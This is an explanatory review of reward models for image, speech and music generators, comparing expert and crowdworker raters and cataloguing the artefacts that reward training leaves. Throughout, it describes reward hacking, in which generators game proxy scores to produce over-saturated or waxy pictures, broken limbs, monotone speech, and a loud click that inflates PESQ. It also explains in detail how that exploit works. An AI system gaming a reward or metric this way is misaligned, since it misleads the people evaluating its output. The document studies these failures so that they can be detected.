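# Expert and crowdworker raters as judges of artefacts in reward-optimised images, speech and music

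## Why it matters who judges generated media

Image, speech and music generators turn a prompt, usually a short written description, into a picture, a stretch of speech or a song. Developers commonly train them in two stages, first to imitate a very large collection of existing pictures or recordings, and then to produce output that people like more. The second stage requires a measure of liking, but training produces too many outputs for people to rate them all. In *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, for example, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) needed scores for tens of thousands of clips to train two music generators. Developers therefore usually collect a limited set of human ratings and fit a separate model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate other outputs. The predicted score is called the proxy reward because it replaces the human liking that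 developers actually want.

The ratings often come from lay raters, who have no professional training in the medium. These may be crowdworkers paid by the task or ordinary users who vote on what they see and hear. The ratings could also come from experts, such as photographers for pictures or sound engineers for songs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the source of the ratings determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. This affects whether training removes artefacts, which are visible or audible faults introduced by the generation or training process, such as waxy skin or a metallic ringing. If raters don't notice an artefact, or don't mind it, their ratings give the reward model no signal to penalise it, so training does not push the generator to remove it.

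### How votes become a reward

The usual raw material is the pairwise comparison: a rater looks at two outputs made from the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn a pile of such votes into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each output a single number r, its reward, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the gap between two rewards:

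P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give each output a 50% chance.

If 75 of 100 lay raters choose a picture with boosted colour over the same picture with natural colour, the gap between the two pictures' scores that fits those votes is the natural logarithm of 75/25, about 1.10, since σ(1.10) ≈ 0.75. A real reward model is a neural network that has to score many thousands of outputs, so it cannot fit each pair exactly. Developers adjust it until its gaps make the recorded votes as probable as possible over the whole collection. Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps.

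Reward models predict human choices between images moderately well. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested four widely used models on a standard set of these choices. The models agreed with the human choice in 62% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because people disagree with one another. But Su and colleagues also point to a weakness in the votes themselves. The two images in a pair often differ at once in style, artefacts and how well they match the prompt, and the vote does not record which difference decided it. A model can therefore predict votes fairly well by learning little more than what looks attractive.

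The formula also leaves out who voted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists one reward per output and no effects of the individual rater among the standard assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose 20 photographers join 80 lay raters in the example above (the numbers are invented). Sixty of the lay raters choose the boosted picture, as before, but only four of the photographers do. The boosted picture gets 64 of the 100 votes, and the fitted gap is about 0.58 in its favour. The photographers' votes alone would have produced a gap of −1.39. The pooled score still rewards the boost and doesn't show that the photographers voted four to one against it.

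Once developers have a reward model they can use it in two main ways. The simple one is best-of-n selection: generate n candidates for a prompt, score them all, keep the winner. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the generator itself so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers then typically maximise

average r(output, prompt) − β × KL(trained generator ‖ original generator)

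The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that drift.

### Overoptimisation

The penalty on drift is there because the proxy reward is reliable only up to a point. Overoptimisation is training past that point, when a higher proxy reward no longer means a better output. The faults it produces are also called reward hacking.

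The standard study is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which dealt with text. Measuring true human preference at every step would have taken too many human judgements, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained against smaller proxies of it. According to the summary in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias's *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward at first rose in proportion to the square root of the drift, then fell beyond some amount of drift. Because a model replaced the human judges, the experiment could not show which faults real people would have caught.

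*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking in image generation as scores rising while humans judge the images to be worse. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on HPS, a reward model fitted to human preferences, and got vivid, over-saturated pictures. They also assembled 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one as free of artefacts and the other as containing them. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely more than the 101 expected by chance.

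Wang and colleagues trained the music generator MusicGen-small on one automatic score at a time. Each run improved the score it was trained on. But training on SongEval, which predicts musicians' ratings of songs, lowered the score from Audiobox-Aesthetics, which predicts audio quality, and vice versa.

Reward training can improve generated media. *Z-Reward* (2026), which presents an image reward model, reports that people preferred the trained generator's pictures in a blind evaluation. Wang and colleagues had seven listeners compare their best music model with the untrained one, and the trained model won 36 of 52 comparisons. But a reward score can rise whether the output is getting better or worse, so somebody has to look and listen. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), a learned judge that served as the training reward cannot also provide independent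 evidence of improvement. The same concern applies less strongly to people. A fresh panel of lay raters will catch many of the reward model's errors, but it will probably miss any fault that the first panel missed because lay raters in general overlook it.

Collecting more votes doesn't fix this either. Aouad and colleagues proved, for a simplified setting, that the achievable gain grows at best like the square root of whichever is smaller, the permitted drift or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, going from ten thousand comparisons to a million raises this upper limit by about a fifth. Their proof also assumes that all voters respond to the same true reward, with random error on top. A liking for strong colour that most lay raters share is not random error, so extra votes from the same kind of people would only measure it more precisely.

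### The rating formats

Studies of generated media mostly collect human judgements in one of three formats.

Pairwise comparison can be used for both testing and training. It suits outputs that have no correct version to measure against, and it is easy for raters. Ties are its weakness, because the plain Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for "no difference". *Reward Lightning* (2026), which presents a method for training video generators, reports that this model often assigns sizeable gaps to tied pairs. The paper instead fits a version that includes ties.

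A mean opinion score is the average of raters' marks on a fixed scale, normally 1 to 5. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, set out the procedure for telephone speech in *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), and speech researchers still rely on it. The marks are relative because listeners compare each clip with the others they have just heard, so scores of 4.1 in one test and 3.9 in another do not show which system is better. The survey *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) advises readers to ignore such comparisons altogether. An average can also hide differences between groups of raters. Three researchers and seven non-technical listeners rated the speech generator *EmoTra-TTS* (2026), to cover both points of view, but a single mean of all ten people's ratings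 cannot show whether the researchers heard something that the others missed.

MUSHRA ("multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor") is a listening test defined in ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). The listener hears an original recording and several versions of it, and scores each version from 0 to 100. The versions include a hidden copy of the original and at least two anchors, which are copies with the higher frequencies cut off. Researchers use these to check the listeners, and exclude from the analysis anyone who scores the hidden copy below 90 on more than 15% of the items. The test needs an original recording, and a song generated from a written prompt does not have one.

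The ITU recommends experienced listeners for MUSHRA tests, and names untrained listeners as a likely cause when most scores fall between 80 and 100. Listeners might give such high scores because they missed the faults, because they heard the faults but didn't mind them, or because they score generously, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

### Detection, weighting and scale use

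Raters can disagree because they differ in what they notice (detection), how much they mind it (weighting) or how strictly they give marks (scale use). Whom one should believe depends on which of these explains the disagreement.

A portrait of someone in a red coat might have its colour boosted so far that the folds in the cloth merge into a flat patch of red. A song might be made so loud that the drum hits lose their punch and the chorus crackles faintly. Given a gentler version of each for comparison, an expert and a lay rater might disagree about the boosted one.

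If lay raters differ from experts in what they detect, a lay rater sees a striking red coat without noticing that its folds have gone, or hears an energetic song without noticing the crackle. If the fault appeared alone, these raters would split their votes roughly evenly and the reward model would learn nothing about it. But it appears alongside qualities they like, so they vote for the vivid picture and the loud song, and the reward model learns to reward the fault along with the colour and volume. Equipment can have the same effect as untrained ears. ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* has participants listen in their own surroundings on their own devices, and the crackle may be inaudible to anyone using a phone speaker on a bus.

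Experts and lay raters may notice the same artefacts but weigh them differently. Both see the flat red patch, but the photographer finds the loss of detail unacceptable, while the lay rater thinks the picture is worth it. Both hear the crackle, but the sound engineer wants the drums back, while the lay listener is happy with a song that stands out at a party.

Raters can use a scale differently even when they agree about the outputs. Suppose experts give the gentle portrait a mean score of 3 and the boosted one 2, while lay raters give them 5 and 4. Both groups prefer the gentle version by one point. But someone who saw only the boosted portrait's scores might conclude that experts had found a serious fault that the public missed. Pairwise comparison removes this problem, because strict and lenient raters who agree on the order cast the same vote. It doesn't show whether raters who disagree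 noticed different faults or gave the same faults different weight.

An experiment can test separately whether listeners hear a difference between two clips and which clip they prefer. Jepsen and Jensen (2026) did this in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, with 92 volunteers and four programs that remove noise from speech. In one task, the listeners heard three clips, two of them identical, and had to find the odd one out. They succeeded in 1,775 of 2,541 trials, or 70%, against 33% expected from guessing. In another task, they said which of two clips they would prefer for everyday listening, or that they had no preference. They stated a preference in 68% of trials. Listeners distinguished one program's output from the clean recording more often than chance would predict, yet on average they liked the two equally.

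If listeners guessed whenever they heard no difference, 70% correct would mean that they heard one in about 55% of trials. They stated a preference more often than that. The comparison is rough, because holding three clips in memory is harder than comparing two. Still, it suggests that some people state a preference between clips they cannot tell apart, and those votes would count the same as any others in training a reward model.

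The expert is plainly better informed only when the raters differ in detection. The expert then knows something about the output that the lay rater doesn't, and it can be checked, such as whether the folds are there. One can also point out the fault and ask the lay rater to choose again. If the choice changes, the first vote was based on incomplete information. If it stays the same, the raters differ in how they weight the fault. The expert may still have something to teach about weighting, for instance that a harsh master becomes tiring over a whole album, but may equally be passing on the taste of a profession. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* points out that low agreement between raters can reflect real differences in what listeners like. When raters differ only in how they use the scale, neither is more correct.

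A fault that only trained listeners can hear may not matter to other listeners, even if it is real. However, the ITU notes that most inexperienced listeners become more sensitive to artefacts after frequent exposure, so a fault that goes unnoticed in a ten-second test may begin to annoy people who use the generator every day.

Anyone choosing raters, or reading a study that relied on them, faces two questions. The first is whether experts catch faults that lay raters overlook or reward, after accounting for differences in taste and strictness. The second is whether, when the two groups disagree, the expert verdict is a fairer standard or the preference of a smaller group. Even if experts do catch such faults, their verdict is not necessarily the fairer standard. The ITU itself says that the result of a listening test is in principle valid only for the group of experienced listeners who took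 part.

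## The faults that reward training leaves in pictures and sound

To compare experts with lay raters, we need to know which faults they are supposed to catch. The checklist below covers faults that researchers have linked to reward training. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS are reward models fitted to human choices between images. PESQ is a formula that estimates speech quality. The last column matters as much as the others because nobody has run viewing or listening tests for some of these faults.

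| Fault | What to look or listen for | Reward in use | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-strong colour | Colours too vivid for the scene, shading lost within them | HPS | Researchers' inspection; one item on a trained panel's list |
| Overexposure | Bright areas with no detail left | ImageReward | A reported tendency, no rating study |
| Waxy or oily surfaces | Skin, leaves or cloth with too little texture or a wet shine | HPS, PickScore | Trained annotators |
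| Bright rims | Unnatural highlights along the edges of objects | HPS | Researchers' inspection; one item on a trained panel's list |
| Broken structure | Bent, doubled or fused objects and limbs | All four image rewards in one comparison | Researchers' inspection |
| Shrill tones | High-pitched sounds over cleaned-up speech | PESQ | 10 audio experts |
| Mouth noise | Clicks, and harsh p, t and k sounds | Emotion classifier | 20 native speakers rated naturalness |
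| Flat pitch | Every sentence on nearly the same note | Transcription accuracy | 27 listeners |
| Dragging speech | Long pauses and stretched delivery | Reward model fitted to expert recordings | Older adults |
| Runaway speech | Utterances that fail to end | Transcription accuracy plus voice similarity | 27 listeners |
| Thin or overfull arrangement | Too few or too many instruments at once | Similarity to game music; number of parts | Comments from musically educated listeners, on overfull pieces only |
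| Sameness | Many outputs with the same pattern | Audiobox-Aesthetics | None, only statistics of the outputs |

### Broken structure in images

Hong and colleagues, whose over-saturated pictures and 202 image pairs came up earlier, also compared several kinds of reward. They trained an open image generator, Janus-Pro, separately under four of them:

- HPS alone;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector used to check whether the things named in the prompt are in the picture;
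- ORM, a language model that takes images as input, fine-tuned to judge whether the picture matches the prompt;
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Each run lasted about 3,000 steps. In the HPS run the measurements began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, and the published curves stop there.

To detect reward hacking, the researchers tracked eight automatic scores during training and looked for runs in which the trained score rose while others fell. No human panel rated the pictures during training. Training on the object detector or on ORM raised that score but lowered HPS, Aesthetic Score (which predicts attractiveness) and DeQA (which measures technical image quality). Training on HPS raised HPS and Aesthetic Score, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. This evidence is indirect because each score has its own biases. For example, a fall in HPS might be welcome if calmer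 colours caused it.

HPS training over-saturated the colour, while the other two rewards produced simpler, less varied scenes built around a single object. Structural faults appeared under all four rewards, such as tennis rackets with impossible shapes, duplicated limbs, and a human body merging into a bear's head. Hong and colleagues show examples of these faults but don't report how many there were before and after training. A score designed to detect artefacts hardly improved in any of their runs. This is strong evidence that the rewards fail to remove structural faults, but weaker evidence that they cause them.

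The 202 pairs of clean and faulty images help to explain the failure. A useful reward should give the clean one the higher score.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
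| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

The object detector and ORM usually gave both images the same score, so they would not push a generator towards the fault or away from it. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, another predictor of image quality, are more worrying because they scored the clean image higher in clearly fewer pairs than guessing would, which means they reward the fault on images like these.

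Combining rewards is a common remedy for reward hacking. In this experiment, HPS and the object detector together gave steadier and more moderate gains than either alone, but the over-saturation remained because HPS still dominated the training. The broken structure also remained, as one would expect if neither score drops when a racket is bent, because their sum then doesn't drop either.

Hong and colleagues therefore built a reward for this one purpose. ArtifactReward puts a question about artefacts to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open language model that takes images as input, and uses the probability of the answer "no":

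score = P(no) / (P(no) + P(yes))

ArtifactReward left the model unchanged and improved the question put to it. Starting from a plain question about unrealistic artefacts, an automatic procedure collected the images the model had got wrong, used a language model to rewrite the question based on those errors, and kept the versions that worked best. The final question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and says to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The procedure needed only about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, although that figure overstates its accuracy if the images used for tuning overlap with the test pairs.

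Adding ArtifactReward to training made the pictures more realistic, at least in the judgement of other models. With the larger, seven-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, Hong and colleagues report these marks from GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, on a benchmark called WISE:

| Training | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 |

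Training with HPS alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic. ArtifactReward more than reversed the loss of realism but gave up most of the gain in attractiveness, a loss the researchers attributed to weaker colour. With the smaller Janus-Pro, by contrast, HPS training alone raised the realism score from 0.355 to 0.452, perhaps because the original pictures were so poor. ArtifactReward raised it further, to 0.576. Language models did all the judging on the benchmarks, so the results don't show whether people would prefer the more realistic picture or the more colourful one.

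### Colour and texture

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that the reward model HPSv2 leans towards reddish tones, while two others, PickScore and ImageReward, lean towards purple and overexposed areas respectively. Citing earlier work, it adds that such models tend to give higher scores to smooth images with little detail. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claims about red and purple. Neither paper measures the colours, so these claims are best treated as practitioners' observations.

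Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, examined the leanings more systematically and found different ones. They studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. For each picture they generated 16 candidates, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained the generator to prefer the best to the worst. They did this with nine reward models and two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. Training with HPSv2 led to bright light, vivid colour and crowded detail, while PickScore led to dim light, muted colour and plain compositions.

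These results partly conflict with the reputations. A leaning towards purple could coexist with one towards muted colour, but HPSv2 can hardly favour both smooth, empty images and crowded ones in general. The choice of generator may explain part of the difference. Training with HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vibrant pictures garish but made FLUX.1 Fill's plain ones more pleasing. Scores from GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, follow this pattern on one of the two benchmarks. BrushNet rose from 79.4 to 82.7 with PickScore training but only to 79.9 with HPSv2, while FLUX.1 Fill rose from 83.9 to 84.2 with PickScore and 84.7 with HPSv2.

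The same experiments also showed overoptimisation. As the researchers gave HPSv2 more candidates to choose from and more training samples, the other reward models' scores improved, but the marks GPT-4 gave fell sharply in the later stages. Ranking the candidates by the average of all nine reward models avoided most of the problem. Averaging helps when the models' biases point in different directions, as with bright and dim light, but not when every model overlooks the same fault, which is why it worked better here than against broken limbs. In the paper's user study, 30 volunteers compared other systems only with the generators trained on this average. Nobody outside the research team judged the HPSv2 and PickScore looks, and the descriptions of them rest on sample pictures.

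"Too red" or "too purple" is therefore a poor item for a rater's checklist. It is safer to show raters the generator's output from before and after training and ask whether the colour and light now suit the scene less well.

Waxy texture also needs to be compared with the output of an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before reward training, because the generator may have had the fault from the start. Ye and colleagues found overly smooth skin and oily sheen on faces in pictures from leading general-purpose generators of 2025, including GPT-Image-1 and Qwen-Image. A rater who finds waxy skin in a reward-trained model's output cannot tell from that output alone whether the reward training caused it.

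### How training produces the faults

The penalty on drift that the previous section described has a known effect in theory. If training worked perfectly, each picture's probability would become

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

with r the reward and β the weight of the penalty, as before. Training of this kind cannot create anything that the original generator never made. It can make a rare fault common. Suppose that one picture in a hundred is garish and that garish pictures score 0.3 higher than the rest (again the numbers are invented). With β at 0.1, a garish picture's weight grows about twentyfold, and garish pictures become 17% of the output. With β at 0.05 they become 80%.

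Real training also produces pictures that the original generator would not have made. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain this geometrically in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*. Plausible pictures occupy only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel grids, and the original generator has learned to produce pictures in that region. Reward training shifts its output. A shift along the region gives another plausible picture, but if any part of the shift points out of the region, the picture leaves it and may show visible artefacts.

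One popular training method makes these faults more likely. It lowers the generator's error on the preferred picture of a pair and raises its error on the rejected one, and there are far more ways to get a picture wrong than right. Han and colleagues proved that a training step moves pictures out of the realistic region whenever part of the shift points out of that region, but they did not prove that this happens at every step.

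They also observe that when the reward measures only whether written words in the picture are legible, the damage to the rest of the picture is easy to see. With PickScore, which scores the whole image, the pictures keep their general appeal and the damage is hard to notice. If that is right, rewards built from human preference leave faults that are easy to miss at a quick look, which matters when choosing raters. The researchers did not test this on viewers.

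Shen, Li and colleagues add a reason why texture and colour suffer in particular. The generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. The early steps determine the layout, and the late ones the texture and colour. Some training methods apply the reward only to the late steps, because carrying it through all of them takes too much computation, so training can change mostly texture and colour. To test this, the researchers used PickScore to train three versions of a generator, one on the early steps, one on the late steps and one on all of them. Annotators viewed the results for 200 prompts, said whether any picture was too saturated, too smooth or short of detail, and marked the worst one. They marked the version trained on late steps far more often.

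### A trained panel against the reward scores

Shen, Li and colleagues also ran a larger human evaluation, which shows how much reward scores can differ from the judgements of careful viewers. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a strong open image generator, with five methods, all using HPS as the reward. Three of the methods (ReFL, DRaFT and DanceGRPO) came from other groups, and two (Direct-Align and SRPO) were their own. A panel then rated pictures from every version.

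| Generator | HPS | ImageReward | Excellent realism | Excellent aesthetics | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 1.115 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 1.195 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 1.178 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 1.218 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 1.223 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 1.118 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

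DanceGRPO raised HPS from 0.289 to 0.297 and ImageReward, which was not the training reward, from 1.115 to 1.218. Yet the share of pictures that the panel rated excellent overall fell from 5.3% to 3.7%. The researchers point to excessive gloss and pronounced highlights along edges. A developer who checked the HPS gain only against ImageReward would have missed this decline.

SRPO shows the reverse. It computes the reward twice for the same picture, once with words for a desired quality added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted one, and trains on the difference:

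reward = f(picture) · (C₁ − C₂)

Here f(picture) is the list of numbers the reward model uses to represent the picture, and C₁ and C₂ are its representations of the two prompts. A bias toward red that adds the same amount to both scores cancels out. The panel's "excellent" ratings rose more than fivefold, while HPS stayed at 0.289. SRPO did have the highest PickScore and Aesthetic Score of the six, so some automatic scores reflected the improvement.

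The panel consisted of 10 annotators and three people described as domain experts, who trained the annotators and calibrated their marks. Five annotators rated the pictures for each of 500 prompts on a four-level scale from "fail" to "excellent". Under the written instructions for realism, a picture dropped one level each for oily surfaces, over-saturated colour, abnormal edge highlights and over-simple texture. A picture counted as excellent overall only if it was excellent on every dimension. These rules explain why just 5.3% of pictures from even the original FLUX.1-dev were rated excellent overall, and they mean that the figure measures how free the pictures were of the listed faults more than how much the annotators liked them.

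The fall to 3.7% could be due to chance, because the five ratings of each picture are not independent. Counted by picture, excellent ratings dropped from about 27 to 19 out of 500, which chance could easily produce. If each of the 2,500 ratings counts separately, the drop is from about 133 to about 93, which is more than chance would usually produce. The decline is more believable because four of the five trained versions ended below the starting point. The instructions also told annotators to judge faults in comparison with the other images. If they saw SRPO's detailed pictures alongside the rest, the contrast may have lowered the marks of all the others, including FLUX.1-dev.

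The larger gap is that no lay raters saw the same pictures. The study shows that trained people with a list of faults disagree with HPS, but not whether untrained viewers would have missed the gloss, or seen it and liked it. Most of the panel were annotators whom experts had told what to look for, rather than photographers or artists themselves, and some of their sensitivity may have come from the list.

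Ye and colleagues responded to the mismatch more radically, by dropping human preference as a reward. They argue that a candid snapshot can be perfectly realistic and still score badly because it isn't beautiful. They rewarded FLUX.1-dev for getting past software that detects fake images and for matching the prompt. Language models, with no human raters, then compared the output with real photographs and picked it as the more realistic 43% of the time, against 13% for the original FLUX.1-dev. The preference score HPS also rose slightly, from 31.2 to 31.9. When a language model also rewrote the prompts to add detail, the share reached 50%, as expected if the pictures were indistinguishable from photographs, but HPS fell to 28.2, below the original model's score.

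### Speech

Reports of such faults are more scattered for sound than for pictures. The review *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025) notes that audio researchers seldom mention reward hacking explicitly, though they presumably face it too.

The clearest demonstration is *The PESQetarian* (de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues, 2024), in which the reward was a formula, PESQ, instead of a model trained on votes. PESQ compares a processed recording of speech with the clean original and predicts the mean opinion score that listeners would give. The ITU standardised it in 2001 and has since withdrawn it in favour of a successor, POLQA, but researchers who build programs to remove noise from speech kept using it. De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues trained one such program to maximise PESQ and another, with the same design, to keep the difference from the clean recording small.

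| Recording | PESQ | POLQA |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy original | 1.97 | 3.11 |
| Trained for small difference | 2.78 | 3.87 |
| Trained for PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 |

A program that cleans up noisy speech was trained to maximise PESQ, a measure of speech quality, and its score of 3.82 would have counted as state of the art. But when ten audio experts rated ten recordings in each version from 0 to 100, they put the program's output last, below the original noisy recordings. The likely reason is a high-pitched sound that the program added.

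In a further run, de Oliveira and colleagues rewarded a high PESQ and heavy distortion at once, to find distortion that PESQ misses. The program learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. They traced this to PESQ's first step, which matches the loudness of the two recordings by adding up their squared sample values. One enormous value dominates that sum, so PESQ gets the level of everything else wrong and underestimates the distortion. PESQ does not penalise the click because a later step multiplies the first sample by zero. Inserting a click into the noisy files, without removing any noise, gave a PESQ of 3.46, enough for fourth place on the public ranking at the time.

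This study didn't compare its experts with a lay panel, but people probably don't need training to hear these faults. De Oliveira and colleagues found them in a quick listen, and the mistake was relying on the score alone.

Subtler faults appear in emotional speech. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned CosyVoice2, a text-to-speech program, on 10,000 emotional recordings by one Mandarin speaker. They compared this version with one trained to score higher on an emotion-recognition model. The reward-trained version produced unnatural mouth clicks and harsh plosives (the small bursts of air in sounds such as p and t), which the reward model wrongly counted as signs of emotion. Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated 50 sentences from each version on a scale of 1 to 5. The reward-trained version scored higher for expressiveness (3.65 against 3.52) but lower for naturalness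 (3.61 against 3.72).

Wang, Gao and colleagues call the loss of naturalness substantial, but the margins of error are 0.07 and 0.13, so the ratings do not firmly separate the two versions. The researchers could identify the clicks, but the average naturalness rating from ordinary listeners barely fell. The average doesn't show whether listeners missed the clicks or heard them and gave them little weight. To make the reward model harder to exploit, the researchers trained it with less certain labels, recordings mixed together and small disturbances chosen to cause errors. With that reward model, expressiveness reached 3.78 and naturalness 3.81.

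Lay listeners easily notice a flat voice. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a Korean call-centre voice to be easy to transcribe. The reward combined the error rate of speech-recognition software with a measure of how predictable the generated sound was. The error rate fell from 2.90% to 2.20%, the lowest of any system tested, but the voice became almost monotone. In 596 blind comparisons by 27 people aged 20 to 60, it came last. Its Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses as in chess, was 753.7, against 1150.1 for the voice before training. That gap implies listeners would choose the earlier voice about nine times in ten.

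Shin and colleagues tried to fix this by also rewarding similarity to the target speaker's voice. The program then often failed to stop at the end of an utterance, and the error rate rose to 42.63%. Listeners still rated it above the monotone version, at 878.7. The researchers got better results by going back to the original voice and training it on 200 pairwise comparisons made by people, then repeating the process with fresh pairs. The rating was 1096.5 after one round, 1190.1 after two and 1064.2 after three. Only the second round beat the original voice, and by a small margin. Training directly on people's choices can evidently go too far as well, or stop being informative, as Shin and colleagues suspect happened here.

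The same kind of reward doesn't always flatten a voice. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* (2025) also combined transcription errors and predictability in its reward, and 10 native speakers of each language rated the trained voices as significantly more natural than the originals. The exception was a smaller model, Llasa-1B, which showed no significant gain. Shin and colleagues built their voice from Llasa-1B, which may partly explain why their result differed, though they had also trained it much further on Korean speech.

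The intended users of a synthetic voice can also judge it. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a voice for older listeners, trained with a reward model fitted to recordings by expert speakers. Plain reward training stretched the speech out and filled it with silences. In the published examples, the reward model scored generated speech at 3.496 and 3.67 and the real recording at 2.668. Older adults gave the voice produced by this training one of the lowest mean opinion scores in the test. A reward learned from experts could therefore also be exploited, and listeners with no stated training noticed that something was wrong.

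### Music

It is often unclear whose taste a music reward reflects. The survey *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025) describes MusicRL, which learned from a very large set of pairwise choices by real users. The set is private, so outsiders can't examine what those users overlooked. *DRAGON* (2025), a method for training music generators, uses a reward built from 2,301 ratings that 63 people gave to 1,676 pieces. That averages fewer than two ratings per piece, so many of the scores depend on a single listener's taste or inattention.

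*SymphonyGen* (He, Nan and colleagues, 2026) rewarded orchestral pieces for sounding similar to five tracks of cinematic game music, and used no ratings. Training cut a measure of dissonance by nearly half, but also cut the average number of instrumental parts playing from about 15 to 6. Whether the thinner orchestra counts as a fault depends on the listener, since clearer harmony may make up for it.

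In their listening test, 32 people compared the result with other systems. Among the 22 general listeners, it had a clear lead of 0.73 points out of 5 on preference over the next-best system (3.55 against 2.82). Among the 10 with a musical background, the lead was 0.10, well within chance. A group that small could not have confirmed a modest lead, but the lead was also much smaller. He and colleagues suggest that educated listeners tolerate harmonic tension better and listen more for structure, which would mean that the two groups weigh the same qualities differently. The test can't rule out that they also differ in what they notice, and it can't tie the difference to the reward because it didn't include the system as it was before reward training. For a second test, He and colleagues added a reward for the number of parts, which rose to about 8. All 17 listeners in that test had a musical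 education, and some found the orchestration "too full".

No single clip reveals the last fault on the checklist. In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) trained a piano music generator on the enjoyment score from Audiobox-Aesthetics, a reward model whose raters' musical training is undisclosed. Fourteen listeners from a computer science department rated ten-second excerpts from the original generator and from a version trained for 200 steps with a penalty on drift. They rated the trained version's excerpts about 1.22 points higher out of 10. The new pieces had fewer pauses and more variation in loudness. Audiobox-Aesthetics also often scored them higher than recordings by celebrated pianists, which Jonason and colleagues take as a sign of the score's limits rather than the generator's quality.

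They then removed the penalty and trained for 1,000 steps. The score rose further, but the pieces became more alike, with the same notes recurring at the same points across a thousand outputs. No listeners rated this version. Listeners with or without musical training might have enjoyed each excerpt if they had heard them one at a time, as in the first test. To detect the similarity, researchers have to play raters several outputs in a row and ask about the set.

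## How lay liking for saturation, contrast and sharpening can be exploited

Most viewers like slightly over-strong colour, unlike a defect such as a bent tennis racket. For decades, vision researchers have strengthened or weakened the colour or contrast of photographs in steps and asked people what they think of each version. Liking usually peaks at or slightly beyond the original and then falls. A reward model that learns only the rise can push a generator far past the peak, to pictures that the same viewers would reject.

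### Preferred colour

Most of the colour experiments vary chroma, which is how far a colour lies from a grey of the same lightness. Multiplying the chroma of every pixel by 1.2 makes a picture more vivid without changing its hues or lightness. Fedorovskaya, Blommaert and de Ridder (1993), in *Perceptual Quality of Color Images of Natural Scenes*, altered photographs in this way and concluded that people generally prefer a picture more colourful than the original.

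De Ridder, Blommaert and Fedorovskaya (1995), in *Naturalness and image quality*, asked ten people to rate the quality and naturalness of altered photographs. Both ratings fell as soon as the hues moved away from their original values. Changes in chroma affected the two ratings slightly differently. The viewers preferred pictures that were more colourful than the original, although they rated those pictures as somewhat unnatural.

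Kuijsters, IJsselsteijn and colleagues (2009), in *Influence of Chroma variations on Naturalness and Image Quality of Stereoscopic Images*, give a clearer idea of where liking starts to fall. They showed two scenes, one picture at a time, to 20 employees and graduating students at a research laboratory. They multiplied the chroma by 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 or 1.8, and also varied the impression of depth on a 3D screen. Quality ratings were highest at 1.2 times the original chroma and naturalness ratings at 1.0, and both were lower at 1.8.

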